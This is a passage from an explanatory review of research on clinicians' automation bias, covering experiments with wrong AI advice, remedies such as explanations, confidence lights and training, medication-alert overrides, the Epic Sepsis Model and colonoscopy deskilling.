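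The specialists Rosbach and colleagues tested were also slow to change their minds. The researchers asked 28 people, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the same people repeated the task with estimates from a real AI model, which was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for one kind of DNA sequencing, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage.

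Participants moved across that line to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assisted estimates. In 29 of these the change corrected a mistake, and in 38 it made a correct answer wrong. The researchers report the 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7%. On average, though, the AI brought estimates closer to the true percentage, so whether it helped these specialists depends on whether one measures how far their estimates were from the truth or how many fell on the correct side of the line.

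Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two estimates made two weeks apart. For half of the images, participants had a ten-second countdown. The AI misled them equally often with and without the countdown (19 of 280 estimates in each condition), but the resulting errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 percentage points instead of 19.

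### Why the estimates differ

Judging by the headline figures, clinicians appear to accept wrong advice 7% of the time, half the time, or nearly always, depending on the study. Much of this variation comes from what the researchers counted.

| Experiment | How often the advice was wrong | Did participants answer first? | Result | What the result is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | 3 of 6 scenarios with alerts | No | 78% missed a dangerous prescription (49% with no alerts) | Scenarios with faulty alerts |
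| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms | No | 54% to 80% gave a wrong rating | Mammograms with a wrong suggestion |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 11 of 21 vignettes | No | 50% accepted the advice | Wrong recommendations |
| Chanda and colleagues | About 1 in 8 decisions | Yes | 35% gave up a right answer | Decisions where the physician was first right and the AI wrong |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on about half of the images | Yes, two weeks earlier | 7% gave up a right answer | All assisted estimates |

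The dermatology rate is about five times the pathology rate, but the two have different denominators. In the dermatology study, CORA's advice turned 17 correct answers into wrong ones. Those are 35% of the 48 decisions in which that could happen, but only 2.3% of all 736 decisions. The pathology study divided by all decisions, and by that measure the dermatology rate is lower. The share of all decisions helps a hospital estimate how much harm to expect from a particular system. It is a poor measure of how well clinicians resist wrong advice, because it falls automatically when the system makes fewer mistakes.

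People are more suspicious of a system that often fails. An experiment with many planted errors may therefore underestimate how readily a clinician would accept any one error, even though it may also exaggerate the total harm from the system.

Difficulty matters because people need a way to tell that advice is wrong. Sánchez suggests that a mark on a scan is easy to check, since the doctor can look at the marked spot, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This could explain why AI improved detection in screening trials but did not help physicians with difficult diagnostic vignettes. It does not explain Lyell's results, because the students could have found out whether the advice was right by opening the drug reference.

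Expertise reduced reliance on the AI in both the mammography and the pathology experiments. Asking participants to answer before they see the AI's advice may also reduce it, if they stick to their first answer. None of these experiments varied this step while keeping everything else the same, so their results cannot show how much it contributes.

### From vignettes to patients

Most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written vignettes or structured tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. The writer of a vignette has already decided which facts matter. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question, repeat an examination or wait a day, and any of these could expose a wrong recommendation. *Do as AI say*, an experiment on physicians' responses to diagnostic advice, acknowledges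 that a web-based test conveys little of the risk in a real decision and leaves out physicians' conversations about their patients.

Experiments differ from practice in ways that could make clinicians either more or less likely to follow wrong advice. A participant in an experiment cannot hurt anyone, so she may take less care than she would on a ward. But she also has no other patients waiting, and she may suspect that the researchers are testing whether she will notice mistakes. The experiments show that wrong advice can mislead trained clinicians, including very experienced ones, but they cannot establish how often this happens in a particular hospital.

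Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial in real care that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) was 98.5% in both groups. Those radiologists may have been just as suggestible as the ones in Dratsch's experiment, but the AI system was right often enough for its help to outweigh any errors it caused.

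*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. The researchers tried to predict from physicians' notes which patients had used the chatbot before the consultation, and did little better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about errors, because a few physicians could have followed a few wrong assessments without making the notes as a whole look different.

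In nearly all of these experiments, a clinician also had to review every output and make a decision about it, so the results do not apply to patients whose scores nobody reviews.

The language models in these studies are older than the ones available at the end of 2026. Their age matters less for the Pakistan trial, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and measured how physicians responded to them, not how often ChatGPT-4o made mistakes. It matters more for Chanda and colleagues' experiment, which depended on the mistakes of Llama-4 Scout, a model they chose because a clinic could run it on its own computers. When they tested the same retrieval system with other models on 2,207 questions, it answered 85.5% correctly with Gemma 3, the weakest, and 93.0% with GPT-5, the strongest. A better model gives physicians fewer wrong answers, but the experiment could not show whether the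 remaining errors are harder to catch, because the physicians saw only Llama-4 Scout's answers.

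## Experiments that try to reduce over-reliance

A better model makes fewer errors, but someone still has to catch the rest. Researchers have tried to help by explaining the model's output to clinicians, rating its reliability, asking clinicians to answer before seeing it, training them, and telling people that they would have to account for their decisions.

A remedy that only makes clinicians distrust the software can do more harm than good. In the invented example with 100 questions, a clinician who ignored the AI would avoid 10 errors but lose 25 corrections. Remedies can also add work. Five extra minutes is little time for one diagnosis, but across 10,000 case reviews a month it adds up to 833 hours, or the work of five more reviewers.

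### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to show what the model based its answer on, so that a clinician can notice when that basis is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

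For six of the nine vignettes, the clinicians saw a model's predictions. Some came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the chest X-ray the model relied on. With a biased model, the heatmap highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

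Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The Hospitalist gives the changes from that baseline:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had considered the faults obvious and expected people to notice them. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% of the participants did not know a model could be systematically biased, which may be one reason they missed the faults. The heatmaps did not appear to make people reject good advice, since accuracy with the standard model was slightly higher with heatmaps than without.

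Heatmaps may add little to an AI prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 87.7% with an AI prediction and to 88.5% when the software also highlighted parts of the image, but the second increase could be due to chance.

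Written explanations have a stronger effect, at least on people without medical training. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026) tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin. Participants saw the AI's prediction alone or with a heatmap, a set of similar images, or a paragraph written by a language model.

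Members of the public had to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles with advice from an AI. When the prediction came with a written explanation, correct advice raised their accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong advice lowered it by 21.1. With the prediction alone, accuracy rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. The written explanation therefore made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. The group given written explanations still gained more accuracy overall than any other group, 7.7 points, because the AI was right on ten of every 12 images.

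The physicians had a harder task, naming the disease from a photograph. Their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and the AI raised that by 21.5 points. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says this is because a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it.

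The experiment is weak evidence for that explanation. Physicians who are wrong nearly nine times in ten have few correct diagnoses that the AI could lead them to change, and replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis doesn't make them less accurate. Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, those who were right only on images that the AI got right, and found more of them among medical students than among physicians. But this measure mixes deference with lack of skill. A physician with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI completely would have about a 78% chance of misdiagnosing both of two images that the AI got wrong, and would usually count as deferential.

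Written explanations may have made the physicians slightly less willing to take good advice. They gained 17.7 points with a written explanation and 25.8 with the prediction alone, though the difference could be due to chance. But the explanations helped physicians recognise when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations. This could help a doctor decide whether to refer a patient to a dermatologist.

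Explanations are hard to use for a list of thousands of patients because somebody must read them. They might be more useful to an analyst looking for patterns across the list than to a reviewer checking each patient. A prediction of pneumonia in one 85-year-old looks reasonable, but the same prediction for nearly everyone over 80 would reveal a fault in the model. These experiments showed explanations one patient at a time, so they did not test this use.

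### A traffic light for each recommendation

A confidence signal shows clinicians which recommendations need the most checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians. Each physician worked through six vignettes and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for every vignette. The researchers had put a clinically significant error into three of the six recommendations.

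Half the trial's physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw an "anchor", a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, meant to remind them that it makes mistakes. With each recommendation, they also saw a percentage and a coloured light. Reviewers graded the answers without knowing which physicians had seen these additions. The group that saw them scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be large or barely noticeable.

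According to the trial's registration entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green at 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. Ratings of 95, 90 and 70 average 85, so the light is red. Ratings of 98, 96 and 94 average 96, so it is orange. A single rating of 99 prevents a green light, so most sound recommendations will probably be orange. The rule also treats a model's stated confidence as if it were measured accuracy. If the three models' ratings are usually too high, the light will seldom turn red.

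The light can stay orange or even turn green beside a wrong recommendation, giving a physician who trusts it more reason to accept the error. Using three models reduces this risk but does not remove it, because different models can make the same mistake and one of the three raters, GPT-5.1, is also the model being rated. The light may also perform worse in practice than in the trial, because GPT-5.1 did not make the planted errors itself and may detect another author's errors more easily than its own.

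The light can also turn red beside a correct recommendation and lead the physician to reject it. The 7.6-point difference is an average, so it does not show whether the additions led physicians to reject any good advice. It also does not separate the effect of the anchor from that of the light, or show whether physicians checked the recommendations carefully or simply followed the colour.

False red lights would be a bigger problem in a hospital than in the trial, where half of the recommendations were wrong. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If 50 of 100 recommendations are wrong, it turns red 45 times, and 5 of those are false alarms. If only 10 are wrong, it turns red 17 times, and 9 of those are false alarms, which physicians would soon notice.

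Still, of all the remedies, this one is the easiest to apply to thousands of patients, because software can produce the ratings without a clinician. A health system could have its reviewers begin with the flags that the models rated most doubtful. It could also run the ratings on patients below the threshold to find records that seem to contradict a low score. But a risk score differs from a diagnosis. If a patient with a 2% risk of suicide survives the month, that does not prove the score wrong, so it is less clear what the three models would be rating.

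### Answering before seeing the AI

Clinicians who write down their own answer first are less likely to base their reasoning on the AI's. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of two orders. Some answered alone and then saw the AI's prediction, while the rest answered with the prediction in view and then reconsidered after the software hid it.

Whether participants saw the AI first or answered first made no clear difference to their final accuracy. Among physicians the gap was about 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other. The share of deferential participants was higher when the AI came first, by an average of 8.4 points among the public, which could be chance, and by 19 points among physicians who saw written explanations. Xu and colleagues call this "clear evidence" for having clinicians answer first. That is too strong,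 because final accuracy was about the same and the measure of deference is unreliable for these physicians.

Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's has a drawback, which *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) suggests may be considerable. The paper pools six simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy images. Everyone recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. The AI was about 80% accurate in most of the simulations.

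Accuracy rose by 3.5 points on average. When the AI disagreed with them, the professionals kept their first answer 72% of the time, and their failure to give up wrong answers was a bigger problem than automation bias. The pooled results convert roughly to a relative self-reliance above 80% (keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong) and a relative AI reliance of about 35% (switching from a wrong answer when the AI was right).

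Two of the simulations illustrate how relying less on AI can mean benefiting less from it. Twelve radiologists reading knee scans deferred to the AI in 13% of disagreements, and their accuracy rose by 1 point. Seven orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays deferred in 44%, and their accuracy rose by more than 9 points. The specialists were no more likely than the radiologists to abandon correct answers. The comparison is only suggestive, because there were so few specialists and each read only 12 images.

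Cabitza and colleagues put "appropriate reliance" at 28%, but this figure understates how well the doctors did. When a doctor and the AI agreed on the right diagnosis, the case counted as appropriate only if the doctor's confidence then rose, so a doctor who was already correct and certain could not meet the standard. The study also had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it cannot establish that answering first made doctors more reluctant to change their minds.

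Readers do not always accept an AI's answer when it comes first. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined readers who gave the second opinion on mammograms. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader would correct it were about twice as high if it came from the AI rather than a human. The readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly marked. Overall accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%, compared with 85.0% with a human) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

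Clinicians who make their own assessment before seeing the AI's may still not re-examine the case properly afterward. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. Some changed a rating because the AI had identified something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

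Reviewers working from a list of flagged patients cannot easily give their own answer before learning the model's. They know that the model considers everyone on the list high-risk, so hiding the scores conceals very little unless the list also includes unflagged patients. If half the charts came from unflagged patients, the hypothetical health system with 10,000 flags a month would need about 32 reviewers instead of 16. A smaller share of unflagged patients would require fewer additional reviewers, but reviewers could then guess that any given chart was probably flagged.

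### Training

Training is meant to teach clinicians what kinds of mistakes the software makes and how to check for them, but much of the over-reliance remains afterward. The physicians in the Pakistan trial had taken a 20-hour course, and errors in ChatGPT's suggestions still lowered their scores by about 14 points. Participants in the traffic-light trial had all completed at least ten hours of training, including practice in evaluating a model's output, yet the anchor and the light improved their scores further.

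Neither the traffic-light trial nor the Pakistan trial had an untrained comparison group, so neither measured the effect of its training course. The two trials also used different versions of ChatGPT and made different comparisons, so the 7.6 points gained in one and the 14 points lost in the other cannot be combined to show that the traffic light removes half the harm.

The content of a course probably matters more than its length. General warnings have not worked well. Students in both Skitka's and Lyell's experiments were told that the automation was sometimes wrong, and still relied on it too much. A course could instead teach clinicians something specific they do not know, such as the possibility of systematic bias, which most of Jabbour's participants had never heard of. The content should also depend on which error clinicians are making. Cabitza and colleagues recommend teaching people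 to trust the software more where they are too reluctant to change their minds, and a course in scepticism would have been wrong for the radiologists they studied.

One advantage of training for population-scale review is that a health system has to train only its reviewers and can do it once. Training 16 reviewers for 20 hours each takes 320 hours, about an eighth of the time they spend reviewing in a month. But training doesn't help patients whose charts the reviewers never open.

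### Telling people they will answer for the result

People who expect to justify their decisions may check more before making them. If so, a hospital could reduce errors by naming a reviewer. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes two flight-simulator experiments on accountability, one with students and the other with commercial pilots. In both, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify that it was working correctly and made fewer automation-related errors.

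Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation Bias* that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. They found a difference only when they later compared pilots by how accountable the pilots said they felt. That feeling may not be what causes pilots to check more often, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

In a later experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students who were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The pilots may have differed because they already took responsibility for the aircraft, so being made accountable by the researchers added nothing. Clinicians also already take responsibility for their work, so putting a nurse's name beside a list probably won't make the nurse much more vigilant.

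Naming a reviewer may still help, because if a hospital names no one, nobody may open the chart. The experiments don't test this, since every participant already had the job of watching the automation. They only test how carefully people check.

Doctors' reliance on AI may also depend on what they expect to be held accountable for. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. On three occasions the radiologists saw results supposedly from an AI, which were wrong for 12 patients. The researchers told them in some sessions that the AI's results would be kept and in another that they would be deleted. When the AI gave a false alarm, the radiologists ordered an unnecessary scan somewhat more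 often if they thought its result would be kept. Six readers are too few to settle the matter, but the finding is worrying. A saved result would show that a doctor had disagreed with the AI, so agreeing with it may feel safer.

The same pressure could affect a named reviewer. Pilots in a simulator can check an automated instruction against their instruments, so more checking should not make them reject good instructions. But a reviewer deciding whether a patient is at risk of suicide has no instrument to check a flag against. If she expects blame for dismissing a patient who later dies, but none for accepting a false flag, the safest course for her is to accept nearly every flag. She would then reject very little correct advice, but she would also remove few false alarms.

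## What happens to alerts and scores in everyday care

Doctors who prescribe drugs tend to override the alerts on their screens, whereas a reviewer who fears blame may accept nearly every flag. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts and found override rates ranging from 46.2% to 96.2%.

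### Medication alerts

The share of overrides that expert reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% in one study to 100% in another. For allergy alerts, it was at least 63% in every study that measured it, while for drug interaction alerts it ranged from 0% to 95%. Each research team wrote its own criteria for an appropriate override, so some of this variation comes from the reviewers' criteria rather than the doctors' decisions. Doctors most often explained an override by saying that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble.

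A high override rate is reasonable when most alerts are wrong. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers read the records behind 382 medication alerts and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. A physician who dismissed all 382 would have been right 93% of the time. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so medication alerts in general are probably relevant more often.

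The same figures also suggest the opposite error, which is going along with irrelevant alerts. Physicians did not override 182 of the 382 alerts, and at least 154 of those must have been irrelevant, since only 28 of the 382 were relevant. Going along with an irrelevant alert can deprive a patient of a useful drug, but override rates do not measure this error.

Some alerts appear only because of a design fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists a reminder meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record.

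Doctors can also override alerts selectively. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* concerns an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. Doctors overrode it 882 times out of 2,361, or 37%. The override rate was 60% when the patient had used such painkillers before and about 4% when the patient had not. This difference shows that the doctors were not dismissing the alert by reflex, although earlier use does not prove that the drug is safe for that patient.

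Other overrides are harder to defend. The 29.4% in Poly's review comes from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of alerts about drugs that are risky for people with poor kidney function. Doctors overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts, and reviewers who examined 289 of the overrides found only 85 appropriate. Forty of the 584 prescribers triggered more than 20 alerts each and overrode 90.5% of those alerts, compared with an average of 70% among the rest.

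That difference fits alert fatigue, in which people who see too many alerts stop considering them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit. But the 40 prescribers may have had more patients with stable kidney disease, and a count of overrides cannot separate the two explanations. All five studies in Poly's review that looked for harm from inappropriate overrides found more adverse drug effects.

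How often doctors comply also depends on what the software lets them do. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1%. The 97% is not evidence that doctors trusted the mandatory alerts, because they had no easy way to override them. If a hospital makes more of its alerts mandatory, its override rate will fall even if the alerts are no more accurate, and doctors cannot easily prescribe correctly when a mandatory alert is wrong.

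### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Most sepsis alerts are false alarms too. More than half of US hospitals use electronic health records from Epic Systems, which released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

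Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The hospital's alert threshold was within the range that Epic suggested. At that threshold, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Those percentages correspond to roughly these numbers of stays:

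| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 840 | 6,100 | 6,940 |
| No alert | 1,710 | 29,800 | 31,510 |
| **Total** | **2,550** | **35,900** | **38,450** |

The model produced alerts for 18% of hospital stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Staff who responded only to the first alert for each patient would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

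Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, much better than the 0.63 the Michigan researchers found. If every patient who develops sepsis is paired with every patient who does not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the patient with sepsis has the higher score. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. The two sides had defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and left out scores that came after a clinician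 had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

If developers define onset as the moment when clinicians act, the model will partly detect the clinicians' own suspicion. Wong and colleagues note in their 2026 study that the first version used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score may then rise and trigger an alert. A validation that uses the wrong cutoff would count this as a successful prediction, although the doctor learned nothing from it.

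### Other hospitals and the pandemic

Later research found that the model's accuracy varied widely between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, possibly because sepsis is hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick people. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, but results differed so much between sites that this average is a poor predictor of the model's performance at any one hospital.

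The number of alerts a model produces can also change suddenly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The model produced alerts for 9% of patients a day three weeks before that case and 21% three weeks after. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain the higher percentage but not the higher total. Michigan's nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020. The researchers did not check how many of the extra alerts were correct. Even correct alerts would have burdened staff in the first weeks of the pandemic, and the hospital's sepsis procedures were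 designed mainly for bacterial infections.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong and colleagues compared the two versions in 2026 on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, with thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The new version's positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one, so staff would see three to seven false alarms for every true one instead of six to 13. The new version did nearly as well when the researchers counted only predictions made before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, since these orders suggest that someone already suspects sepsis. When it was right, its median lead over the clinicians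 ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four sites.

These results may overstate the model's accuracy. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a clinician to do both. A false alarm could therefore help create a record of sepsis that makes the alarm look correct. The researchers point out that recorded sepsis did not become more common after the switch to the new version. This is only partly reassuring, because the old version had already been producing alerts at all four systems and might have had the same effect.

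Researchers can avoid this problem by running a model silently, with the scores hidden from clinicians. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this for 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. Under the definition they had used to train the model, 5,832 patients had sepsis, and a threshold that caught 82% of them had a positive predictive value of 11.4%. Under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure, only 2,366 patients had sepsis, and the positive predictive value was 6.8%. The choice of sepsis definition, over which Epic and Michigan had earlier disagreed, can therefore change a model's apparent accuracy a great deal.

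Dutta's team also tested whether the new version still depends on clinicians' suspicion. Using only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75, although a measure of precision improved. Using only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order did not change the AUC. The model may still partly reflect what clinicians already suspect, but these results do not show how much.

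The number of false alarms also depends on whether researchers count patients or alerts. At Tufts Medicine, another Massachusetts system, Tuttle and colleagues found six false alarms for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once. When they checked the scores hour by hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alarms for every true one. The second figure is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience.

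Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff, and Wong and colleagues recommend it. But in the Tufts data, muting them for eight hours lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think that an early false alarm often muted a later alert that would have come just before the sepsis. They tested the general version of the model, and a version retrained on local patients might do better. A hospital can also have someone sort the alerts before they reach the ward, as Kaiser Permanente does with remote review.

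### Heart tracings that the computer misread

Clinicians in ordinary practice also accept wrong output. ECG machines have long printed a suggested diagnosis alongside the tracing. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) examined six months of tracings from 31 primary care centres in southern Sweden. The computer had diagnosed atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, two disorders of heart rhythm, in 988 patients. Specialists reread the tracings and found that 89 of the diagnoses (9%) were wrong.

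The primary care doctor's interpretation was on record for 77 of the 89 cases. The doctor corrected the computer's mistake in 41 and accepted it in 36 (47%). Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need. These drugs prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation but can cause serious bleeding. None of the 12 had a major bleed on record. In nine cases, the doctor asked a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time.

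*Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) reports on 382 patients whom a computer had wrongly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. The hospital doctors who ordered the tracings corrected most of these errors, but failed to correct them for 92 patients (24%). Thirty-nine patients received inappropriate treatment, and 43 left with a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation based on the computer's mistake. A wrong diagnosis like this can stay on a patient's record for years and affect later treatment.

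*Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites Bogun's study as evidence of automation bias. It may be, but some of the doctors would have misread the tracings without a computer. Lindow and colleagues describe an experiment in which hospital residents interpreted 57% of a set of tracings correctly on their own and 48% when they also saw a wrong computer diagnosis. The wrong diagnosis therefore raised their errors only from 43 to 52 per 100 tracings. If the Swedish doctors were similar, poor skill at reading tracings explains more of their 36 errors than deference to the computer does. More ECG training or a specialist's second reading would then help more than warnings about trusting computers.

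### Mammography and colonoscopy

Computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on an image, was used in mammography before the current generation of AI, and it raised the worry that radiologists would search less carefully if they thought the software would catch what they missed. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 experiment in which readers detected significantly less when they expected such help. This effect could occur even if the software never gave wrong advice. AI raised cancer detection in the Swedish mammography trial, however, so the effect does not mean that newer systems make screening worse overall.

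Budzyń's own study examined how doctors perform without AI once they are used to working with it. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

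The finding drew wide attention and several objections. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

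Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity that the centres used for patients on their waiting lists. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop in detection, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether they were rushing. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

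Lost skill alone does not easily explain another of the study's results. On days when the AI was on, the detection rate was 25.3%, also lower than before the software arrived, although this difference could be due to chance. In randomised trials, such software has raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Either the doctors had become worse even with its help, or the patients or the workload had changed. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same.

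*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. After its removal, they returned to their starting level, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. These results make a loss as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely for these doctors, though the two studies counted different growths.

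A Japanese study also found no loss of skill over three years, according to the letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). But the letter also reports that, in that study, doctors working without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those working with it, perhaps because the software drew attention to trivial growths.

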